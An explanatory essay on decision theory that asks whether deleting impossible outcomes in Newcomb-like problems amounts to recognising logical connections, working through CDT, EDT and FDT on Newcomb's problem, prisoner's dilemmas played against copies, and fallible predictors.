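# Pruning impossible outcomes and recognising logical connections in Newcomb-like decision problems

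## The claim that pruning and logical connection are the same

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when the result depends partly on circumstances outside its control. In Newcomb-like problems, unlike most everyday choices, something outside the agent matches its choice although the choice does not cause it. Examples are a prediction made yesterday and the move of an exact copy of the agent. Philosophers have disagreed about such problems since 1969, and the leading theories imply opposite choices.

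One response, called pruning, is to delete every impossible combination of act and circumstance before comparing the options. Another is to include the match in the analysis as a logical connection, a link that holds because both events result from the same or related computations, whether or not either causes the other. In September 2014 a commenter on an essay by the researcher Nate Soares asserted that the two responses are "simply the same thing". The assertion has much to support it, but it can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

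### How a decision table works

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz works through her case in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, with these payoffs:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

This is a decision table. Each row is an act, each column is a circumstance, and each cell gives the value the student puts on that combination. A decision tree shows the same combinations as branches. The student prefers not studying whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8). One act dominates another when it has a higher value in every circumstance listed, so not studying dominates studying.

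The conclusion is silly, because studying makes passing more likely and a comparison within each column leaves that out. Expected utility accounts for it by multiplying the payoff in each cell by the probability of that circumstance if the agent performs the act, then adding up the row. Suppose the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

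Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) differ over which probability belongs in a cell. EDT uses the probability of the circumstance conditional on the act, such as the probability that she passes given that she has studied. CDT uses the probability that the act would bring the circumstance about, with everything the act does not cause held fixed. For an ordinary exam the two probabilities are the same, because studying is evidence of a better result only because it causes one.

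Suppose instead that studying is useless, and that a diligent temperament leads some students both to study and to write good exams. The student can still be 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% if she doesn't, because studying would be evidence about her temperament. Under EDT, studying therefore still has the higher expected utility, 0.1 against −0.6. Under CDT, passing has the same probability *p* whether or not she studies, since nothing she does now affects it. Not studying is then better by 6 − 2*p*, which is at least 4. For a causal decision theorist, the argument from dominance is therefore sound in this story, although it was a blunder in the original.

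The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. CDT favours two-boxing and EDT favours one-boxing, and Schwarz reports no consensus after more than fifty years of debate.

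### The exchange under Soares's essay

Soares, who worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* (2014) to persuade readers that CDT is broken. He published it on his own blog and reposted it on the forum LessWrong. He mentions in the LessWrong version's opening note a talk at Purdue University the following week. The university's record of Soares's *Why Ain't You Rich?* (2014) dates that talk to 18 September, so he posted the LessWrong version the week before.

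Soares describes CDT as an operation on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each relevant quantity and arrows from causes to effects. To evaluate an act, the agent sets the node for its own choice to a constant, recalculates everything downstream, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. His first example is a case where this works well. A fortune teller can read people's destinies from their palms, and a customer is deciding whether to have surgery for a luckier palm. A good destiny is worth $100 and a bad one $10, the two are equally likely, and surgery costs $10. CDT calculates an expected $45 with surgery and $55 without it, because changing the palm does not change the destiny. Someone who reasoned from the correlation between lucky palms and good destinies would have paid for the surgery.

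Overwriting the agent's move causes trouble when the agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. The copy's move stays where it was, as though the two moves could differ, when in fact they must be equal. "There is a logical connection, even though there is no causal connection," Soares writes, and he thinks CDT goes wrong by ignoring it. He uses "Newcomblike" for problems in which other agents have knowledge of one's decision procedure, a definition that suits this diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a wider definition, on which the essential feature is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that the act does not promote. The case of the student with the useless books is Newcomblike on the wider definition but not on Soares's.

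In the LessWrong discussion of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, one commenter suggested that CDT seems unsuited to these problems because people apply it to outcomes that do not exist. On this view, two-boxing and leaving with $1,001,000 is not a valid outcome of Newcomb's problem, and one copy cooperating while the other defects is not a valid outcome of the game between copies. Pruning such outcomes first tends to remove many of the differences between CDT and EDT.

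The student's table shows why. If the correlation with temperament is perfect, everyone who studies passes and everyone who does not study fails. Under EDT the two mismatched cells already have zero weight, so studying scores 1, not studying scores −2, and deleting the cells changes nothing. Under CDT, with *p* at 0.5, studying scores −3.5 and not studying scores 1.5, because half the weight in each row is on a cell that the student is sure will not occur. Deleting those cells leaves CDT with one payoff in each row, the same 1 and −2. The dominance argument no longer applies either, since no column still has two payoffs to compare. This may not count as a repair, because the pruned table now favours studying, which is still useless in this story.

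Philosophers had considered similar moves. The encyclopedia entry describes the view that, if the prediction is certain to be accurate, Newcomb's problem reduces to a choice between $1 million and $1,000, and rejects it as an oversimplification. Three months before Soares's essay, Pruss (2014) arrived at pruning through a technical difficulty, which he discusses in *Some issues with causal decision theory*. CDT averages an option's value over causal hypotheses, but a hypothesis may be incompatible with the option, such as the hypothesis that somebody has brainwashed the agent into not choosing it. The option's value under that hypothesis tends to be undefined. Pruss describes, and later questions, the natural solution of dropping the incompatible hypotheses from the sum and dividing by the total probability of the rest.

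Deleting impossible outcomes brings CDT closer to EDT but can still leave them with different weights. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an option is incompatible with the third. Deleting the third and rescaling gives the first two weights of 0.625 and 0.375. EDT instead uses their probabilities conditional on the option, which might be 0.9 and 0.1 if choosing it is strong evidence for the first. Deletion accounts for impossible combinations but ignores any other evidence the act provides about the remaining hypotheses, so the commenter was right to write "many differences" and not "all".

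Another commenter did not object to pruning itself, but replied that "CDT with pruning" makes no sense as a procedure until somebody specifies which branches to prune. The commenter added that outright pruning will often fail anyway, because the agent may only be able to conclude that a branch is highly improbable, and therefore that pruning is the same as recognising logical connections in Soares's sense.

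The defence of pruning was that this work belongs to an earlier stage. A decision theory applies to a model of the world, and the model should already establish that a jump from the hundredth floor is fatal, or that a given outcome cannot happen. Similarly, one part of a chess program generates the legal moves and another ranks them, and the ranking part needs no theory of legality. But the rules of chess exclude acts, and a programmer can list the legal ones without asking how the program will choose among them. In Newcomb's problem both acts are legal. The pruner wants to exclude a pairing of an act with a prediction, and the only reason to exclude it is that the prediction tracks the choice, which is the fact Soares criticised CDT for leaving out.

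Commenters had a similar argument further down the thread. One analysed the game between copies as a table with only two outcomes and said that CDT, properly applied, gets it right. Someone replied that this "hardcodes logical influence as causal influence". If the copy is a light-year away, the agent's choice can't causally influence its move, because no signal could reach it in time. Someone else proposed redrawing the graph so that a single node feeds both players' moves, and was told that deciding how to draw the graph is itself part of the decision theory. The commenters disagreed about what kind of fact makes the other outcomes impossible and whether the decision theory must supply that fact, but nobody disputed which outcomes were possible.

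### What a theory of logical connection has to supply

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call the link "subjunctive dependence" when two events depend on the same computation. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its choice as the output of a function and asks which output would have the best results, counting every place where something runs or predicts that function. Their chapter on what is wrong with CDT is subtitled "Impossible Interventions", which could also describe the pruning commenter's complaint. Few academic philosophers have accepted the theory. Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he thinks the account is wrong.

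FDT also appears to need a kind of conditional that ordinary decision theory can do without. "If the student had studied, she would have passed" may have a false "if" clause, but it describes a way things could have gone. If a computer program returns 10, however, it is logically impossible for that same program to return 5 on the same input, just as it is impossible for 7 to be even. A conditional with a logically impossible "if" clause is a counterpossible. An agent whose decision procedure is a fixed computation has only one logically possible output, yet to compare its options by FDT it has to suppose each output in turn, including the impossible ones. On Robert Stalnaker's standard analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a conditional of this sort is true if its consequent holds in the nearest world where the "if" clause holds, and automatically true if there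 is no such world. "If the program returned 5, the agent would get a million" and "if the program returned 5, the agent would get nothing" are then both true, so the agent can't use them to decide which output to prefer. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, present logical counterfactuals, their term for conditionals that would allow this comparison, as a promising path for future research. Other writers would place the problem outside decision theory. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, argues that some of the puzzles about agents who foreknow the results of their choices are problems for theories of subjunctive supposition, not for CDT.

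Pruning may not avoid these problems, even though it requires only a judgement about which combinations are possible. A commenter asked what pruning could mean for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world, where only one outcome is logically possible to begin with.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that the two are the same could mean, first, that an agent who prunes always chooses the same act as an agent who reasons from logical connections. This is the verdict reading, and a single problem in which they choose differently is enough to refute it. How much their agreement shows depends on how the pruning was done. Someone in the thread remarked that all decision algorithms give the same answer if you prune every branch but one, and agreement reached that way doesn't count in favour of any of them. A fair test therefore has to fix the pruning rule before anyone looks at the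 verdict.

The second commenter's argument more directly supports a claim about knowledge, that nobody can tell which cells to delete without knowing the logical connections. This claim does not hold for every deletion, since Pruss's brainwashed agent and the fall from the hundredth floor both call for one without involving a shared computation. It is plausible for combinations that are impossible because two events come from one computation, and the chess analogy does not refute it there. But it is weaker than it sounds, because a procedure can depend on a piece of knowledge and still discard most of it. A table with two rows, two columns and two deleted cells looks the same whether the deletions reflect a shared computation, a common cause such as the student's temperament, or plain causal influence. If the right choice ever depends on which of these explains the deletions, someone who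 has only the pruned table cannot make it reliably.

The replacement reading, the most ambitious, is that either procedure can stand in for the other in every problem, so a theorist who has one can drop the other. It implies the verdict reading, but the verdict reading does not imply it, because two procedures might agree wherever both give an answer while one sometimes gives none. The second commenter's remark about improbable branches, made while equating the two procedures, counts against the replacement reading. Pruning can only keep a cell or delete it. With a predictor who is right 95 times in 100, every cell stays possible, so pruning deletes nothing, although the prediction still depends on how the agent decides.

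A defender of pruning can instead keep the unlikely cell in the table and give it a low probability, but this needs a rule for setting that probability. If the rule is to use the probability conditional on the act, the defender has adopted EDT. If the probability comes from an account of what the predictor computes and how that relates to the agent's own computation, the defender is recognising logical connections under another name. In that case logical connections have replaced pruning, not the reverse. Deletion can also remove too much. Another commenter pointed to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where an agent who rules out whatever conflicts with what it sees may eliminate outcomes that a different strategy would have reached.

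## Playing against a copy of yourself

Soares argues against CDT mainly with a game he calls the token trade. Two players sit in separate rooms, one red and one green, with no way to communicate. The red player starts with a green token and the green player with a red one. A token is worth $200 to the player whose room has the same colour and $100 to the other. Each player either keeps the token or gives it to the organiser, who takes it to the other room. The player whose acts are in the rows ends up with:

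| | Other player gives | Other player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gives | $200 | $0 |
| Keeps | $300 | $100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. Let *p* be the probability that the other player gives. Neither player can influence the other, so under CDT *p* is the same in both rows. Giving is worth 200*p*, and keeping is worth 300*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* + 100. Keeping is better by $100 at every value of *p*, so a player who follows CDT doesn't need to estimate *p*. Two such players leave with $100 each instead of the $200 each they would get by both giving. Soares finds this unsatisfactory but does not count it as a refutation, since a player who expects the other to keep the token has nothing to gain by giving.

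In the "mirror token trade", the organiser first clones the player, and the clone is the opponent. The two are in rooms of different colours, so for anyone bothered by that small difference, Soares offers a stricter version in which a deterministic, colour-blind program plays against a copy of itself. The copies will make the same move. Under CDT, keeping the token still comes out $100 ahead, because neither move causes the other. Soares thinks it would be insane to keep the token here. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each twin gets $1 million if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and the other twin gets nothing. Twins who follow CDT defect to gain an extra $1,000, and each get $999,000 less than twins who cooperate.

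### Deleting the mismatched outcomes

Pruning removes the $300 and $0 cells, because one copy cannot give while the other keeps. The player now gets $200 by giving and $100 by keeping, so they should give.

The pruned table also shows that no single value of *p* makes the CDT calculation correct for both rows. A player who gives will receive $200, and 200*p* equals 200 only if *p* is 1. A player who keeps will receive $100, and 200*p* + 100 equals 100 only if *p* is 0. At *p* = 0.5, the player calculates $100 for giving and $200 for keeping, which reverses the correct amounts.

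A causal decision theorist can answer that these sums are meant to compare what each act would add to a situation that the copy's move has partly settled, not to forecast what a player who gives or keeps will take home. The player has no influence over the copy's move, so on this view it is not a defect that the sums differ from the actual winnings.

### A node for the shared computation

A theorist who doesn't want to delete cells needs another way to record that the moves match. It is not enough for an ordinary causal graph to show the original player as the copies' common cause. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, explains why using two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are both about to multiply 678 by 987. Somebody has heard from a trustworthy source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and gives each a 50% chance. She has also inspected the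 complete physical state of both machines. In a causal graph, the factory that built them can explain a correlation between their screens, but once she knows the state of each machine, learning about the factory adds nothing, and the graph implies that the screens are independent. A bet that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would then have a 25% chance of winning and be worth $25, but Yudkowsky points out that she would not pay ten cents for it.

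Her only remaining uncertainty is about the arithmetic, and it applies to both screens. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the output of the multiplication, with an arrow to each screen. He claims that uncertainty about a calculation obeys the same rules of dependence and independence as uncertainty about a cause, so a graph can represent both. He does not claim that an abstract product acts on physical objects. A TDT agent treats its own decision the same way. It adds a node for the output of its decision computation, draws an arrow to everything that carries out that computation, and evaluates an option by setting the node to it.

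FDT keeps the extra node, and the arrows from it represent subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares count causal dependence as a special case. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since a different display would have led to a different note. Coincidences don't count as subjunctive dependence. For example, the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo may both be pink, but if the scribe had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. An FDT agent holds fixed whatever does not subjunctively depend on its output, including coincidences.

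In symbols, let *V* be the payoff and E its expected value, and let do(*X* = *x*) mean overwriting node *X* with *x*, as CDT does with the agent's act. The agent then chooses the option *a* with the highest value of:

- E(*V* | act = *a*) under EDT
- E(*V* | do(act = *a*)) under CDT
- E(*V* | do(output = *a*)) under FDT

In the mirror token trade, setting the act yields the familiar 200*p* for giving and 200*p* + 100 for keeping. Setting the output changes both moves together, so giving yields 200 and keeping yields 100.

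*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) represents the same structure as a "logical graph" with arrows from one algorithm to both players' moves. It also considers an opponent who matches the player's move 80% of the time and makes the opposite move otherwise. That opponent's move has two parents in the graph, the player's algorithm and a random factor. With the token-trade payoffs, giving is worth 0.8 × $200 = $160 and keeping is worth 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $300 = $140, so the player should still give, as they should at any matching rate above 75%. Pruning deletes no outcomes here, and CDT applied to the full table still favours keeping by $100.

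This advantage over pruning depends on having the graph. Soares and Fallenstein describe two obstacles to building one. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm in the physical world, even if the opponent ran a disguised version or one written in another programming language. It would also need to know what else changes when the algorithm's output changes, such as the decisions of agents who have only an imperfect model of it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The problem doesn't arise in the mirror token trade, because we are told that the players are copies, but that is also all a pruner needs to know.

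### Which node the agent should set

The commenter under Soares's essay wanted the causal graph redrawn much like the logical graph, with the agent's function at the top and the two moves as its outputs. CDT would then need no repair. The arithmetic supports this, since setting the top node to giving yields 200 and setting it to keeping yields 100. Whether this is still causal decision theory depends on what the top node represents and whether such a thing can be a cause.

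Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, gives at least three candidates for the node that an agent sets when it decides. An agent can set its act, which makes it a causal decision theorist. It can set its innards, meaning the physical circuitry between its senses and its acts. Or it can set the output of its algorithm, as in TDT. A reply under the post adds that in each case the agent must treat the node it sets as uncorrelated with everything except the node's effects. Salamon tests the options on a single prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who cannot scan the agent. An agent that sets its innards cooperates only if having cooperative innards would physically cause the opponent to cooperate. An agent that sets its algorithm's output also cooperates if it thinks it likely enough that the opponent's move comes from the same algorithm.

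The table below shows how the three choices differ when applied to the token trade. The last column is for an opponent who runs the same algorithm as the player but has no shared history with them. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar case, in which two species independently arrive at the same decision theory.

| What the player sets | Against a clone | Against an opponent of independent origin |
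|---|---|---|
| Its act | Keeps | Keeps |
| Its physical circuitry | Gives only if the setting comes before the cloning | Keeps |
| The output of its algorithm | Gives | Gives |

Of the rows that allow the player to give, the middle one is closest to ordinary causal reasoning, and a causal decision theorist has defended something like it. Spohn had favoured two-boxing in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012) he argues that CDT supports one-boxing once the graph is complete. The usual graph has nodes for acts and other events. Spohn adds one for the decision itself, by which he means the whole complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention.

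His clearest example is the toxin puzzle, which he takes from Gregory Kavka. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, at midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day that would make them ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks for the intention at midnight, and payment doesn't depend on whether the person drinks. By noon there will be no reason to drink, so anyone who thinks ahead seems unable to form the intention. Spohn draws a graph in which the person really decides before midnight, and the decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then the rational choice, and the person drinks the next day without reopening the question. Removing the decision from this graph leaves a "shadow arrow" from the drinking to the earlier scan, which looks like backward causation but only reflects the missing common cause. A pruned table likewise keeps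 only the outcomes in which prediction and choice match, without showing why they match.

Spohn does not accept every correlation as a reason to act. Ellery Eells had also put the decision into the graph, but as an effect of an earlier, unknown common cause. Eells argued that someone who knows their own decision situation learns nothing more from the act, and so should two-box. Spohn agrees with him about that graph, and would not advise a person with a gene that causes both smoking and cancer to quit smoking. He makes an exception only where the decision itself is the common cause.

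In the mirror token trade, the player would therefore have to decide before the cloning, since a decision made in the red room cannot cause anything in the green one. A player who first hears about the game in the red room seems to be too late. For Newcomb's problem, Spohn answers that a rational person may have been committed all along and only discovers this by reflecting, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. The difficulty does not arise in FDT, because a function's output is not tied to a particular time. However, FDT requires an arrow from a mathematical fact to a physical event, which a causal decision theorist may be unwilling to draw.

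### When both methods give the same scores

In the mirror token trade, pruning and FDT recommend the same act and give each act the same score. A short proof shows when their scores match in general.

Let U(*a*, *s*) be the payoff of act *a* in circumstance *s*. Assume that pruning leaves exactly one circumstance, *f*(*a*), for each act *a*. Assume also that the circumstance would be *f*(*a*) if the agent's computation returned *a*. After pruning, the row for *a* has a single cell with probability 1, so *a* scores U(*a*, *f*(*a*)). Under FDT, the agent sets the output to *a*, the circumstance becomes *f*(*a*), and *a* again scores U(*a*, *f*(*a*)). The two methods therefore agree on each act's score and rank the acts identically. EDT also gives these scores if the agent is certain that each act *a* occurs with *f*(*a*) and gives every act a nonzero probability, because the probability of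 *f*(*a*) conditional on *a* is then 1.

Yudkowsky builds a kind of pruning into TDT. An agent should never imagine, or give any probability to, a world in which two reliable runs of one computation return different results, because it can see that such a world is inconsistent. The agent can still suppose outputs that are impossible for it, because it doesn't yet know which options it will reject. TDT therefore requires the agent to delete the two mismatched cells in the token trade and keep both matched ones, although a fixed program can produce only one of them.

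The proof needs both assumptions. The opponent who matches the player 80% of the time violates the first, since two circumstances remain in each row. The second fails if the opponent is a stranger whose moves have matched the player's in every earlier round by coincidence, like the colours of the two calculators. A player who concludes from this record that mismatches are impossible will delete the same two cells as before, and give. Under FDT the moves have no connection, so *p* is the same in both rows and the player keeps the token. It is fair to object that the player who gives has misjudged what was possible, but the mistake cannot be detected from the pruned table, which is identical to the one for a copy.

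The proof also has an unstated step, which gives the remaining cell in each row probability 1. Suppose the player starts out thinking that the copy will give with probability *p* = 0.2. Deleting the mismatched cells leaves a weight of 0.2 in the row for giving and 0.8 in the row for keeping. If the player stops there, giving scores 0.2 × 200 = 40 and keeping scores 0.8 × 100 = 80, so keeping scores higher. Giving scores higher only if *p* is above one third. To get 200 and 100, the player must divide each row's score by the weight left in that row. Pruss does the same when he divides by the remaining probability in his treatment of incompatible hypotheses.

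Before this rescaling, the copy gives with probability 0.2 whatever the player does. Afterwards, it gives with probability 1 if the player gives and 0 if the player keeps. The copy's move now varies with the player's, which CDT rules out for anything the act does not cause. Rescaling the table as a whole produces a single new value of *p*, but using that value in both rows brings back the deleted cells, and keeping wins by $100 again. Comparing $200 with $100 without using probabilities also fails, because these payoffs come from different columns, and the comparison already assumes that the player's act settles which column applies.

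So "prune first, then apply CDT" describes the procedure misleadingly. The player ends up with weights that CDT would not allow, and the rescaling has introduced the dependence between the two moves. To that extent, the commenter who equated pruning with recognising the connection was right about copies, though the rescaling would be the same whatever the reason for the match.

### Whether the copy's move is fixed

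A causal decision theorist will object here, as one did in the comments on Soares's essay, that the player is better off defecting whatever the clone does. If the player's move influenced the clone's, or the player cared about the clone's wealth, the game might no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

Soares called this "broken counterfactual reasoning" because it assumes that the two moves must be independent if neither influences the other. He also proposed another game, in which the player hands over a program that must output either "give" or "keep". The program plays the token trade against itself, and the player receives only what its first run earns. Soares would happily pay $150 to play. A program that gives would earn him $200, for a profit of $50, and a program that keeps would earn him $100, for a loss of $50.

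The example is less decisive than it looks, because a follower of CDT would also pay the $150. Whoever writes the program causes both of its moves, so CDT recommends writing a program that gives. The objection was about someone already in the room, after the copying, and the objector can consistently say that the right program to write beforehand is not the right move to make now. Yudkowsky and Soares connect the two cases with the principle that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to act as though one had done so. They report that some causal decision theorists reject this principle and accept that rational choices can be inconsistent over time, so the disagreement about copies is largely about the principle.

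Another commenter conceded that CDT does badly when the world responds to the program an agent is running, but added that any theory can be made to fail this way. For example, the universe could charge $100 to anyone who runs a particular program. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedure as such. The mirror token trade is fair by this standard because its payoffs depend only on the two moves. A player who gives gets $200, whatever their reasons for giving.

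Another argument for giving does not rely on programs written in advance. Two copies of a deterministic agent are in identical rooms light years apart, each with a whiteboard. If one wants a certain word to appear on the other's board, it only has to write the word on its own. No signal passes between the rooms, but the method never fails, and neither copy could make the boards differ even if offered a prize for it. According to the argument, this is as good as control for an agent deciding what to do. If the agent can put a word on the distant board by writing it, it can also get the distant copy to give by giving, and the copy has the same control over the agent.

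Most people would say that a deterministic agent's lunch is up to the agent, even though the past has already settled what it will be. Someone who accepts this needs a reason other than determinism to deny that the agent also controls what its copy writes on a distant whiteboard, which is settled in the same way. A causal decision theorist can reply that the agent causes the lunch but does not cause the writing on the other board. The whiteboard example doesn't settle whether that difference matters, because both sides agree about what will be on the boards.

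A sceptic may compare the copies to two atoms that start in identical states in separate boxes. The atoms will always move alike, yet neither controls the other. A defender of the argument can reply that we speak of control when we describe the copies as agents who weigh options, and atoms can't be described that way. If that is right, control over a distant copy requires more than the impossibility of a mismatch. It must also be up to the player which of the two matched outcomes occurs. Deleting the mismatched outcomes does not establish this, since the same deletion would be correct for the atoms.

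## Newcomb's problem with a perfect and a fallible predictor

An exact copy always makes the same move as the original, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem may only be very likely to match the agent's choice. Varying the predictor's accuracy shows what happens to pruning when the match is uncertain. According to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010), Nozick deliberately asked for high accuracy rather than perfection because he wanted to exclude backward causation. Some philosophers think a perfect predictor would amount to a time machine. However, pruning is most persuasive when the predictor cannot be wrong.

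### Two tables for the perfect predictor

The LessWrong post *“Fake Options” in Newcomb's Problem* traces the disagreement to two ways of picturing the payoffs. A two-boxer pictures four outcomes:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A one-boxer pictures two:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
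| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | not possible |
| Two-boxes | not possible | $1,000 |

In the first table, two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column, so it dominates. In the second, the agent prefers $1 million to $1,000. The post's author thinks that anyone who still considers the other two outcomes is mistaken about the facts. Newcomb seems to have agreed. Benford, who worked with him, recalls him saying that he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being.

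A reader of the post objected that decision theory needs impossible outcomes, adapting an argument from Gary Drescher. A rational pedestrian has had 100 opportunities to walk into traffic and has never done so. She infers that she cannot do it, that traffic therefore cannot hit her, and that she may as well cross. Her mistake is to delete an outcome because she will never choose the act that leads to it. Someone pruning outcomes can avoid this mistake by never deleting a whole row. The second table keeps one outcome for each act, and its deletions rest on the predictor's reliability, which holds whichever act the agent chooses.

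*Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes* (Oesterheld, 2017) proposes as a general principle that an outcome that cannot occur should be irrelevant to a choice. A small change to the problem shows that CDT violates this principle. Let *q* be the probability that the opaque box is full, which CDT holds fixed. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose the organisers add a rule that anyone who takes both boxes when the opaque box is full must hand everything back. With a perfect predictor, nobody will ever have to do so, but under CDT the rule reduces the value of two-boxing to 1,000(1 − *q*). CDT therefore switches to recommending one-boxing whenever *q* is above about 0.001. The one-boxer's table is the same with or without the rule.

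A causal decision theorist will reply that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Under the original rule, taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more than taking one either way. Under the new rule, taking both would forfeit the million if the box is full. The agent can accept these claims about what an act would cause without expecting to perform it. In another LessWrong discussion of the perfect predictor, a defender of this reading of CDT described its hypothetical acts as miraculous interventions, in which something from outside changes the agent's choice without changing the past. On this reading, such an intervention doesn't have to be possible.

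The reply has some force, because people often have reason to consider outcomes that they are sure to avoid. The shock is why nobody touches the electric fence. But touching the fence would cause the shock, so someone who prunes impossible outcomes while keeping a row for every action would keep the shock too. A one-boxer denies that taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000. Oesterheld's principle therefore can't settle the dispute alone, since both sides can agree to ignore irrelevant outcomes and still disagree about what would happen if the agent took both boxes.

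### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

Now let the predictor be right with probability *p*, whichever act the agent chooses. The expected payoffs conditional on each act are:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000*p*
- Two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *p*)

The expected values of one-boxing and two-boxing are equal when 2,000,000*p* = 1,001,000, or *p* = 0.5005. EDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor is any more accurate than this, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. More generally, EDT recommends one-boxing if the probability of a full box given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger.

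Yudkowsky and Soares work through the problem for a predictor that is 99% accurate. One-boxing is then worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. (They print the first figure as $999,000 for EDT, but their probabilities give $990,000.) Under CDT, two-boxing is better by $1,000 at every level of accuracy.

Pruning gives a different pattern of choices, shown in the last column of the table. The agent deletes the impossible outcomes and then applies dominance to those that remain, or compares the payoffs if each act has only one outcome left.

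| Accuracy *p* | One-boxing (EDT) | Two-boxing (EDT) | Deletion plus dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Two-boxes |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | Two-boxes |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | Two-boxes |
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 | Two-boxes |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | One-boxes |

At an accuracy of 0.999999, all four outcomes are possible, so the agent deletes none of them. Two-boxing then dominates, and the agent's expected payoff is about $1,001. If the predictor is perfect, the same agent one-boxes and gets $1 million. Neither EDT nor CDT has such a jump in expected payoff. EDT switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at an accuracy of 0.5005, where the two options are equally good, and CDT always two-boxes.

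One could reject the dominance step, as even some two-boxers do. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells argue that the causal dominance principle is false and defend two-boxing on other grounds. But an agent who rejects dominance needs another way to choose when every outcome is possible, and deleting impossible outcomes doesn't provide one.

*“Fake Options”* treats the mismatched outcomes as impossible or "hugely unlikely", without distinguishing the two. That suggests a looser rule, which deletes any outcome whose probability is below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 1%, the agent's choice would still switch abruptly, but at 99% accuracy instead of 100%. The agent would one-box against a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time, but two-box against one who is right 98% of the time, although by EDT's calculation one-boxing is then worth $980,000 and two-boxing $21,000.

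A cutoff can also delete outcomes that matter. Suppose the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, but anyone who takes only the opaque box and finds it empty must pay $10 billion. An agent who ignores outcomes with a probability below 1% will one-box, for an expected loss of about $9 million, even though two-boxing has an expected gain of $2,000.

The rule has to compare the cutoff with the probability of the circumstance given the act, rather than with the overall probability of the outcome. If the agent is 99.9% sure that she will one-box, then both outcomes of two-boxing have an overall probability of at most 0.1%, and a rule that used overall probability would delete the entire two-boxing row. She would then be reasoning like Drescher's pedestrian.

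### Whether infallibility should matter

Some people find it natural to take both boxes from a merely excellent predictor but only one from a predictor who is certain to be right. In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, Arif Ahmed (2015) argues that treating the two cases differently is irrational, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. By "infallible" he means certain to be correct as things actually are, which is weaker than being unable to err.

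The case for treating them alike is easy to see in a table whose columns record whether the prediction is right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates when the outcomes are divided by whether the prediction is right. One-boxing is better by $999,000 if it is right, and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if it is wrong. At an accuracy of 0.999999, weighting these advantages by their probabilities gives about $998,999 in favour of one-boxing and about $1 in favour of two-boxing. Someone who one-boxes only when the predictor is infallible therefore gives the $1 more weight than the $998,999.

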